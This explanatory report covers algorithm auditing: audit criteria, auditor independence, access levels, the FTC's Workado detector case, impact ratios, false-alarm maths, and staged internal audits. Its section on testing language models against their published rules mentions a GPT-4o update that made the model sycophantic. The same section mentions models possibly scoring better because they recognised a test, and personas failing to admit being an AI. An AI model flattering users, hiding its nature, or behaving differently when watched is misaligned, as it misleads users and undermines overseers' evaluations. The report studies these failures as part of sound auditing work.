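# Algorithmic auditing: comparing what a system is said to do with what it does, from inside and from outside

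## What an algorithm audit compares, and who carries it out

An algorithm audit compares what an automated system should do with what it does in use. "Algorithm" here covers anything that processes data automatically, from a simple statistical score to a large language model. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, search engines, video recommenders, facial recognition and chatbots. Some companies audit their own systems, some hire an outside firm, and some learn from the press that outsiders have audited their systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists five purposes for audits: checking compliance with regulations, deciding on certification, validating designers' claims, monitoring an organisation's own practices and looking for vulnerabilities.

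No one has settled what the term "algorithmic audit" requires, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls it "ill-defined and inexact". *Auditing algorithms*, from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), uses "audit" as an umbrella term for work that ranges from reading an organisation's policies to inspecting its data and models. Older auditing professions define their terms more precisely, and those terms apply to algorithms with little change.

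### Criterion, evidence and finding

*Guidelines for auditing management systems*, the general auditing standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" involving criteria, evidence and findings. A criterion is a requirement against which evidence is compared. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criterion, such as records, measurements or observations. A finding is the result of the comparison, either conformity or nonconformity. A page of error rates yields a finding only when the rates are compared with a stated acceptable rate.

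Suppose a vendor sells résumé-screening software and promises that it treats men and women alike. An auditor has to decide what would count as "alike", and might choose this criterion: among equally qualified applicants for the same job, the software recommends men and women for interview at rates no more than two percentage points apart. To gather evidence, the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, identical except for the applicant's sex, and counts the recommendations. The software recommends 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the gap is six points and the finding is nonconformity. With a tolerance of ten points, the same evidence would have produced a finding of conformity.

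The vendor's promise is part of the software's *nominal specification*, which is what the system should do according to its makers, its documentation, or the standards and laws that govern it. The six-point gap is part of its *actual specification*, which is what the deployed system does, as far as evidence about its behaviour can establish. An audit criterion is a testable statement drawn from the nominal specification, with a metric, a threshold and a population. "Nominal" and "actual" are descriptive labels here, not terms of art. The nearest phrase in the literature is probably Cen and Alur's "claimed specifications", but it covers only the developer's claims, and a law can bind a system whose developer has claimed nothing.

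Such gaps also occur in real systems. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how a researcher named Edelman compared Google's search results in 2010 with the company's public statements. Google had said that it would never use hard-coded rules to favour its own services, but Google Health came first every time Edelman searched for health-related keywords. The DRCF describes a similar case in which the Australian competition regulator found that Trivago, a hotel comparison site, favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

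A system can also match its owner's intentions exactly and still fail an audit. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, in 1960, and travel agents came to use it to book flights on many airlines. Sandvig and colleagues write that American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and so chose ranking criteria that put American's own flights there. Rival airlines compiled data on the pattern, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, according to Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the whole system. SABRE met its owner's design goals but failed against an expectation of neutral display, which the Board later turned into a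 rule. An auditor who reports that a system "works as specified" therefore has to say whose specification it was.

Sometimes the makers have promised nothing precise, and the auditor takes the criterion from elsewhere. Metaxa's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania audited chatbots on American abortion law by building a data set of each state's law, collecting thousands of answers to questions people might ask, and checking the answers against the data set. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont, and the chatbots generally did worse for states with more restrictions. An auditor who set a criterion only for the national average could have missed this problem, so a criterion needs to specify the population it applies to as well as a number.

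Definitions differ somewhat on whether auditors must choose their criteria in advance. Cen and Alur define AI auditing by reference to "predetermined criteria". *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, has a looser working definition: "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". That definition includes exploratory work, in which researchers look for problems without knowing what form they will take. It seems right to count such work, since outsiders often cannot know in advance what to test. But calling behavior "problematic" requires a standard, and researchers who choose the standard after seeing the data can more easily choose one that the system fails.

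### Three kinds of auditor

The DRCF's regulators distinguish audits by an organisation's own staff, audits by outsiders whom it appoints, and audits that regulators, researchers or others undertake on their own initiative. These are *internal*, *commissioned external* and *independent external* audits in this report. The longer names are necessary because authors use "external" and "third-party" differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hired it and "third-party" if it did not, as with regulators, journalists and non-profits. A study of the audit field, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, divides audits into first-party audits by internal experts, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no relationship to the company. ISO also distinguishes three parties, but its second party is a customer or someone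 else with an interest in the organisation, and its third party includes certification bodies as well as regulators.

| Who carries out the audit | Term used from here on | Cen and Alur | Montreal AI Ethics Institute | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of the organisation | Internal | Internal | First-party | First-party |
| An outside firm that the organisation hires | Commissioned external | External | Second-party | First-party if it acts on the organisation's behalf, third-party if it certifies |
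| A regulator that the organisation has not hired | Independent external | Third-party | Third-party | Third-party |

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "third-party audit" alone whether the company announcing the audit paid for it.

The word "independent" can also mislead. New York City's Local Law 144, which governs automated hiring tools, requires a bias audit by an "independent auditor", but Cen and Alur classify that auditor as external, by which they mean hired. Such an audit counts as commissioned in this report, however scrupulous the firm.

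Not all writers accept that a company can audit itself. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, adopts Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" with accountability as its aim, but allows the auditor to belong to the organisation that built the system. ISO's general vocabulary offers a way to reconcile independence with internal auditing. Internal auditors can show independence through "freedom from responsibility for the activity being audited", in the wording reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page. A separate audit team would meet that test, unlike the engineers who built the product. Diakopoulos (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Auditing AI Behavior*, preferring "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's checks of its own work.

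### What the auditor can reach

An auditor with *black-box access* can only submit inputs to a system and observe the outputs, as anyone using a chatbot can. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect the system's internals: its code, its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input). *Outside-the-box access* is access to information around the system, such as training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced this last term and includes source code in it. Cen and Alur treat source code as white-box, and this report follows their usage.

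Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to a model's weights to crash-testing the car and then examining every component. Casper and colleagues call intermediate levels of access grey-box. For example, an auditor might see the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words but not its weights.

Access tends to follow from the auditor's position. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, who designed a stage-by-stage procedure for internal audits, observe that outsiders can reach only a model's outputs, while employees can get at training data and intermediate versions of the model. As a description of the usual case this is fair. As a rule it has too many exceptions:

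- A university researcher who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access and no relationship with the developer at all. Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluation of AI has historically used models of this open kind.
- Developers of leading proprietary models had, by early 2024, invited some outside auditors in and given them black-box access with little more than summary documentation.
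- An employer that licenses screening software from a vendor may have its own audit team, but those insiders can often only query the vendor's model.

An auditor's access and position give a reader different reasons for doubt. Access limits the evidence the auditor can collect. Position affects which questions the auditor asks, who can shape or withhold the report, and whether anyone should take its conclusions on trust. Complete access does not remove a conflict of interest, nor does independence from the company make up for a limit of 500 queries. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, therefore lists the auditor's identity and the resources available to the auditor separately. Its review of existing evaluation reports found that most left out such details, including conflicts of interest and the type of access.

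### Where the practice comes from

The financial audit is the oldest relative of the algorithm audit. Raji and colleagues write that when automated accounting arrived in the 1950s, corporate auditors kept to their manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and the passage of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then needed to examine the systems directly. Metaxa points out that audited companies have to give financial auditors their data, an advantage most auditors of algorithms lack. Financial auditors also have agreed standards, and the DRCF warns that without these an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

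The idea of checking a program against its written specification comes from software engineering. IEEE (2008), a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, describes an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance", which checks whether software and the process used to produce it meet the applicable specifications, plans, procedures, standards and regulations. The standard, which IEEE made inactive in 2019, lists audits as one of five kinds of review, alongside inspections and walk-throughs. Auditors working this way need the plans and specifications, so they generally need the organisation's consent.

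The third origin of algorithm auditing is the "audit study" of the social sciences, a field experiment that tests for discrimination. Two people, or two fictitious applicants on paper, approach the same landlord or employer, alike in every relevant respect except race or sex, and the researchers record who gets the better response. They do not ask for the subjects' consent, because an employer who knew about the test would behave differently. Metaxa dates these studies to the civil rights movement of the 1960s, while Sandvig and colleagues credit government economists who studied American housing in the 1970s. Paper applications allow a closer match than live testers, who always differ in more than the trait under study. Two résumés can be identical except for a name such as Emily or Lakisha. Researchers kept the designs simple, with coin tosses for assignment and plain percentages for results,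 partly so that a judge could follow them.

Researchers applied this method to software before the practice had a name. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Penn HCI's course slides place this result near the start of AI auditing. The following year, Sandvig and colleagues proposed "algorithm audits" as a general programme for investigating internet platforms. They described five designs, ranging from reading disclosed code to testing platforms with scripted fake users or paid volunteers.

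They also saw that the old method would have to change. Housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit would usually focus on one company, because a single company could dominate a market. In some countries, Google had as much as 98% of the search market. This made the work more like investigative reporting or a prosecution than a survey, and they expected organised opposition from the companies. They conceded that some of their designs stretched the word "audit".

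Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote *Auditing AI*, a short book with eleven authors that MIT Press published in 2026. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book, lists a historian, a sociologist and a journalist alongside the computer scientists. The book defines an audit, in a, passage Diakopoulos quotes, as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. This definition covers all the sources of a nominal specification and doesn't limit who does the evaluating or how much they can see. Metaxa, who also co-wrote the book, describes AI audits more narrowly in the Penn Engineering interview, as a way to learn how a system works without direct access to its internals. That description fits most independent external audits, but it would exclude those by an employee who can read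 the source code or a regulator who has obtained it by legal order. The book's wider definition is more useful for comparing these kinds of audit.

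## Turning a claim into a test

A nominal specification can be an accuracy figure that a vendor advertises or commits to in a contract, a design document written by engineers, or a rule that legislators make for everyone who uses a certain kind of tool. Developers of language models also publish long sets of rules for how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, for example, Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, and concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

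Few of these texts can serve as audit criteria unchanged. A criterion needs a property to examine, a metric, a threshold, a population and a period. "Our software is fair" gives only the property, and a vague one. Advertisements often give a metric and a number but don't specify the population, and the result can depend on which population is tested.

### An accuracy claim that failed

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling AI-generated text from human writing. It advertised 98.3% accuracy. An auditor could turn the advertisement into a criterion like this:

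| Part of the criterion | What the advertisement supplied | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Telling AI-generated text from human writing | The same |
| Metric | "Accuracy" | Share of all texts that the tool classifies correctly |
| Threshold | 98% | At least 98% |
| Population | Text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard "and more" | Marketing copy, blog posts and essays, half by people and half by those four systems |
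| Period | None | The version on sale in a named month |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged the claim in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint issued in August 2025. According to the complaint, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic and non-academic text and posted the results online. The 98.3% figure came from the academic text. On non-academic text, both human and AI-generated, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose, so the lower figures were the relevant ones.

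Those two figures measure different things, but an FTC press release blurs them. It gives 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", whereas in the complaint 53% is the share of AI-generated texts that the model caught. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss also covers only AI-generated texts, and a coin would wrongly flag half of all human writing as well. If both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified more than 74.5% of the human texts correctly to reach 74.5% overall. Workado's claim fails on either figure, but a professor looking for cheats and a student afraid of a false accusation need to know different error rates.

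The FTC did not have to run the detector itself. It alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the order described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company may advertise a detector's effectiveness only with competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The description would help later auditors see which population the company had tested.

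### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to get from a rule to an audit finding. It defines a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The criteria are observable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy. Each must be concrete enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain. The paper also calls for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and at least some published results.

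Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for New York City's bias audit law. The company must show that its data fall within one year of the start of the analysis. It must justify its definition of a "positive outcome", because a tool's interview rates and hiring rates can give different results. It must also list every setting that users can change, identify those that affect outcomes, and disclose the settings used in the analysis. Without these requirements, a company could choose an old data set, a convenient outcome or an unusual configuration and still report a correct calculation.

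In the version Lam and colleagues develop, the company does the testing and submits the evidence, and the auditor checks it, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. They argue that auditors who run their own tests may lack the distance to judge the results impartially. That worry is reasonable, but their approach lets the company make most of the choices before the auditor arrives. They also concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping.

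A criterion audit has to end in an outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Lam and colleagues contrast this with a risk assessment, which can produce an open-ended list of concerns. Regulators, customers and the people a system affects need to know whether it met the standard before they can act on the audit. If the audit reports only a page of ratios, an employer who reads it has to decide alone whether they are good enough.

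The authors are cautious about how much a bare "pass" can convey. Financial auditors choose among four kinds of opinion, each with a settled meaning, and one, the "disclaimer of opinion", lets an auditor explain why no opinion is possible. Algorithm auditors have no equivalent in general use. The European Union's rules for audits under its Digital Services Act provide for "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative" outcomes, while New York's law does not require a tool to pass. Readers would probably learn more from a finding on each criterion, with the option of "insufficient evidence", than from a single grade. All the authors work for BABL AI, which sells these audits, and they acknowledge a business interest in wide adoption.

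### Where claim and behaviour part

A failed criterion shows that a claim and a system disagree, but not why. The two can part at four places.

A claim can misstate what a system was designed to do. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children. Caseworkers received the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers had chosen this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a programme, so a model that worked as designed could still miss them.

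**The code departs from the design.** A programmer might intend to exclude applicants' sex from a hiring model but leave the column in by mistake. In systems that learn from data, much of the behavior comes from training rather than code, and training can go wrong without a programming error. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published rules. OpenAI attributed the change to poor weighting of feedback signals.

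**The same code can be configured differently at each site.** Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, had run in 40 hospitals and clinics by 2021. Each hospital's medical team negotiates the vital-sign thresholds that trigger an alert. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, audited the system using 2,874 records from a single hospital. The same software could have quite different error rates at a hospital with other thresholds.

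The conditions of use differ from those tested. Workado's customers submitted marketing copy to a model that had scored 98.3% in tests on academic prose. The developers of the child-welfare model left 16- and 17-year-olds out of training and testing, yet the system scores them every month. Operators can also use a system on people the rules exclude. The law restricted a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires to a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations documented searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

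The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Correcting an advertisement won't fix a hospital's badly chosen thresholds, and retraining a model won't help if the operator is searching for the wrong people.

### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The usual metric for hiring tools is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the reference group, usually the most selected one. The imaginary résumé software in the previous section recommended 30% of the men and 24% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. Under the *four-fifths benchmark*, from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software just meets this benchmark, although it failed the earlier two-point criterion.

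Lam and colleagues require a company to justify the disadvantage if a group's ratio falls below 0.8. That seems the right way to use the number, because it leaves out a lot.

A ratio doesn't show the size of the gap. Selection rates of 2.4% and 3% give 0.8, and so do rates of 40% and 50%, but the first pair differs by 0.6 percentage points and the second by ten. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The résumé software rejects 70% of men and 76% of women, and dividing those rates gives 0.92, which looks closer to equal than the 0.8 from its selection rates. A ratio also doesn't show sampling error, which can be large when few people from a group apply.

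Impact ratios can also miss disparities between subgroups. For example, a tool might select 50% of white men and Black women but 30% of Black men and white women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The selection rate would be 40% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race would both be 1. Comparing the four combined groups would give a ratio of 0.6. New York's law requires ratios for combinations of race and sex, which would reveal this disparity but not one involving age or disability. Calculating the ratios also requires demographic data that many employers lack or have for only some applicants.

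An organisation can improve a fairness measure without helping anyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared methods for narrowing the gaps between groups in models trained on US census survey data. One method set a different decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Tomar measured gaps in error rates, not impact ratios, but the résumé vendor could similarly raise its impact ratio to 1 by recommending 24% of men instead of 30%, and no additional woman would get an interview.

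The largest omission in a comparison of selection rates is probably whether the selections were correct. In the Robot Laura audit, 67.9% of the positive predictions for men aged 18 to 39 were right, compared with 39.3% for women of the same age. The system also missed real cases disproportionately often among these women. Comparing how many men and women received alerts could not have revealed either problem.

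### Rare cases and false alarms

The share of positive predictions that are right, known as the *positive predictive value*, depends on how common the positive cases are. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through an AI-text detector. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of AI-written essays, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of human-written ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, the calculation goes as follows:

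- Of the 100 AI-written essays, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 human-written essays, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495.
- It therefore flags 590 essays in total, and 95 ÷ 590, or about 16%, of the flags are right.

In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p* (the proportion of positive cases):

positive predictive value = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

With the same detector, 68% of flags are right if 10% of essays are AI-written, and 95% are right if half are. A vendor who tests on an evenly split data set can truthfully report the 95% figure and sell the tool to a university where only 1% of essays are AI-written and five out of six flags would be false. The detector would need a specificity of about 99% for even half its flags to be right at that university. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be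 99% accurate.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe four patterns in their audits across Latin America, Africa and Asia, including performance claims that "collapse under prevalence analysis". Their main example is the child-welfare model. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.94, which means that 94% of the time, the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated from the family than to a randomly chosen child who was not. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and at the system's alert threshold, the model missed 27% of them. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean "94% accurate" might wrongly ignore a child without an alert.

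The audit attributes the high AUC partly to the rarity of separation. But AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it does not show how many alerts are right. Neither does the 73%, which is a sensitivity. The audit's other figures allow an estimate. The system suggested alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores, or 50 in every 1,000. Only 3 of the 1,000 would be separated, and the model would catch about 2 of them, so about 4% of alerts would concern a child who was later separated. Even a perfect model could reach only 6% with that threshold. Whether this is acceptable depends on what follows an alert, since offering help to the 48 other families does much less harm than investigating them.

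Outsiders cannot check these figures against the original report. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 but never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have released its findings only in anonymised form.

### Testing language models against their own rules

Accuracy claims come with a number, but the written rules for language models contain instructions such as "be rationally optimistic", and the auditor has to decide what would count as breaking them. Three recent projects have turned such rules into tests, usually by splitting a document into separate statements, writing prompts that make each statement hard for the model to comply with, and having another language model grade the answers.

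Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models, all since superseded, with 20 prompts for each statement in three sets of rules. Their main measure used each company's own model to judge whether its models followed its rules, on the reasoning that they should at least satisfy the company's own evaluator. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Google's score is the hardest to interpret because the rules used for its models came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, and the study doesn't establish that Google meant its Gemini models to follow them.

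Some failures in this study show a flaw in the rule rather than in the model. OpenAI's rules required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. When a prompt described an emergency, several models gave instructions for CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues consider the wording a mistake because CPR would prevent the harm. Such conflicts seem to be common. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles in documents like OpenAI's against each other, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. An auditor who finds one has to choose an interpretation before marking a response as a pass or a fail.

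OpenAI has since run an internal audit of this kind. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested its models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, the company's published rules. A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts described simple, everyday situations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the scores by importance or by how often each situation arises in real use.

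An outside audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, used harsher conditions. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An automated agent then pressured the models over several turns of conversation, and the researchers checked each suspected violation against the document. The violation rate fell from 15.0% (Sonnet 4) to 2.0% (Sonnet 4.6) for Claude models, and from 11.7% (GPT-4o) to 3.6% (GPT-5.2) for GPT models. The remaining failures included cases in which an operator had given the model a persona and a user asked whether it was an AI. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from training on the rules, from better training in general, or from the models recognising that they were being tested.

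GPT-4o appears in both of the last two studies, with results that look inconsistent. It fell short on 28% of OpenAI's everyday prompts but committed violations in only 11.7% of the outsiders' adversarial scenarios. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different thresholds, since OpenAI counted a score of 5 out of 7 as a failure, whereas the outsiders counted confirmed violations. Neither percentage means much without its criterion, but both studies found that later models did better than GPT-4o.

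*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes "behavioural evidence", which comes from observing a model, from "process evidence" about the procedures a developer follows. All three projects supply behavioural evidence. Process evidence could help explain why the models improved, a question the outside researchers had to leave open.

### When the specification itself is wrong

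In each of these tests, the auditor accepts the rule and looks for departures from it. But the rule itself can be the problem, as with SABRE. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) discusses the best-known case, which researchers described in *Science* in 2019. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to identify patients who should receive extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

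The model predicted cost competently, but the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit limited to the developer's own criterion would probably have missed this. If the criterion was predicting cost accurately, the auditor would have compared predicted costs with actual ones and found a good match. Checking Black and white patients separately would not necessarily have helped, since a model can predict both groups' costs equally well even when those costs reflect unequal treatment. An impact ratio might have raised suspicion, but the vendor could have replied that the groups differed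 in their need for care, and the auditor would have needed data on how sick the patients were to answer that.

The result depends on which part of the nominal specification the auditor tests. Health systems used the algorithm to find patients who needed more care. For that purpose, patients with the same score should be about equally sick, whatever their race, and the algorithm fails this test badly. An auditor could therefore have found the problem without rejecting the product's stated purpose, but only by testing the choice of cost as the measure of need.

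Ragnedda and Ruiu want every consequential audit to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the chosen measure represents the underlying goal. The child-welfare audit shows that this can work. Its auditors learned that the developers had chosen the most predictable target over the one closest to a violation of children's rights, which they could not have learned from the scores alone. They had broad access to the data because the institution that funded the system had asked for the audit. Outsiders seldom have such help, but a company's own staff can question the choice of objective before the model is built.

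## How an internal audit works, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues designed their audit procedure for products that a company has not yet launched. A dedicated team of employees compares the product, and the way engineers are building it, with the company's declared principles. The company may change or drop the product because of the team's findings. The procedure has five stages, each of which produces "artifacts", or documents that record the work. Raji and colleagues discuss cancelling a project mainly at the final stage, so the last column of this table is partly an inference.

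| Stage | What the auditors receive | What the stage produces | What could stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product request and the company's principles | An ethical review and a social impact assessment | The intended use conflicts with the principles |
| Mapping | Existing records and access to staff | A map of who did what, interview findings and a first list of possible failures | A foreseeable failure is too severe to accept |
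| Artifact collection | Design documents, model cards and datasheets | A completed checklist | Required documents are missing |
| Testing | The system itself and the ranked list of failures | Test results and a chart of ethical risks | The system breaks one of the principles |
| Reflection | Everything from the earlier stages | A plan for fixing problems, a history file and a final report | The engineers cannot carry out the plan |

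Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose principles are transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Another client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. The photo booth is probably the more instructive example because it looks harmless at first.

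### Scoping and mapping

During scoping, the auditors read the client's request, look for similar products and ask whom the system could affect, but they hardly touch the software. An internal ethics board reviews the proposed use. Raji and colleagues want the board to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, since developers often cannot see their own assumptions. For the photo booth, the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer. A poor child-abuse screening tool could contribute to a child's death or separate a family without good reason. Company X could turn down either client at this point, before it has spent much.

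The intended use determines how strict the audit should be. Raji and colleagues take this idea from medical devices, where American rules require more design controls for a brain implant than for a tongue depressor. A tongue depressor differs from an ice-lolly stick only in its intended use. A smile detector that triggers a camera would likewise need a much stricter audit if an employer used it to judge job applicants.

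Mapping begins with the auditors recording who made which decisions and interviewing those people. A series of reasonable decisions can result in a bad product. For example, one engineer might train the smile detector on celebrity portraits because the collection is large, and another might set a strict threshold so that the camera doesn't fire too early. Together, these choices could leave some older customers without a photograph. Interviews can also reveal judgements that a metric doesn't show. An engineer who prefers missed smiles to false alarms, for instance, has decided which customers to inconvenience.

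At this stage, the auditors begin to see how the photo booth could cause harm. Some autistic people express emotion differently, and people in some cultures don't smile for formal photographs. The booth's design would exclude them even if the detector recognised every conventional smile.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

The auditors record such problems in a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a standard method in safety engineering. Engineers in aerospace and medical devices use it to list the ways a design could fail, work out the effects of each failure, and rank the failures by priority. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had applied the method to ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

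A simple way to rank failures is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Many versions add a score for how hard the failure is to detect. The auditors of the photo booth might start with these figures, which are illustrative:

| Failure | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software does not recognise an unconventional smile | The customer gets no photograph | 4 | 3 | 12 |
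| The booth stores faces without consent | The customer loses control of biometric data | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The software misses more smiles among older customers | Older customers get worse service | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The client reuses the software to judge mood | People draw false conclusions about customers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Multiplying likelihood by severity can hide important differences. A frequent nuisance (likelihood 5, severity 1) scores the same as a rare disaster (likelihood 1, severity 5). This hardly matters for a photo booth, but the auditors of the child-abuse tool should probably deal with potentially fatal failures first, however unlikely they seem. Raji and colleagues consider likelihood and severity together, without multiplying scores, and grade each risk high, mid or low.

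The list of possible failures depends on what the people writing it can imagine. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics blame purely risk-based governance for failing to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis, and they recommend adding open-ended "what if" questions. They also warn that designers picture an idealised system, while users work with the real one and may use it for something else. If engineers carry out an FMEA alone, they could easily miss the possibility that a client will reuse a smile detector to judge mood.

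### What model cards and datasheets contribute

The auditors also need to know exactly what the system should do. In a *model card*, developers state what a model is for, how they built and evaluated it, and how it performs for different groups of people. A *datasheet* describes a data set, including how its creators collected the data and whether there was an ethical review.

A model card can supply much of a system's nominal specification. If the developers of the smile detector write that it misses at most 5% of smiles among adults of any age, the auditors have a metric, a threshold and a population, so they can use the statement almost unchanged as a criterion. The card also records the intended use, which helps the auditors recognise misuse. Raji and colleagues use the smile detector's model card to identify the risk that someone will treat a smile as a sign of happiness.

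A datasheet is more useful for finding where such a claim might fail. Company X trained its detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. According to the hypothetical datasheet, 77.8% of the people in CelebA are 45 or younger, which gives the auditors a reason to test the detector separately on older customers.

Auditors need to check these documents too. Raji and colleagues describe 85.8% of the people in CelebA as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned. The figures are almost certainly reversed, since most of the celebrities in it have light skin. An auditor who trusted them might look for problems in the wrong group.

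The audit proper cannot begin until the auditors have ticked off every required document on a checklist. If one is missing, they can order the product team to write it or write it themselves. If they write it themselves, they may save time, but they will then judge the product against a specification they partly wrote.

Missing documents are a common problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that developers who work on several projects at once often regard documentation as slow and optional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, found some improvement. Early studies often found no such documentation, while more recent ones describe designated staff who produce it, and a few companies count it towards performance targets. But standards still vary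 between teams, and staff struggle to update documents as fast as engineers change the models.

### Testing and the decision to launch

In the testing stage, the auditors try to cause the failures on their list. They might take a photograph of a smiling customer, alter only the person's apparent age, and see whether the detector still responds. Suppose it misses 4% of smiles among customers aged 45 or under and 15% among older ones. The auditors would raise this failure's likelihood rating from 3 to 5, which would increase its product from 9 to 15 and move it to the top of the list.

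In Raji and colleagues' example, the detector performs worse for groups that are rare in the training data, which threatens the fairness principle. The auditors also see a threat to privacy, since the booth handles images of faces.

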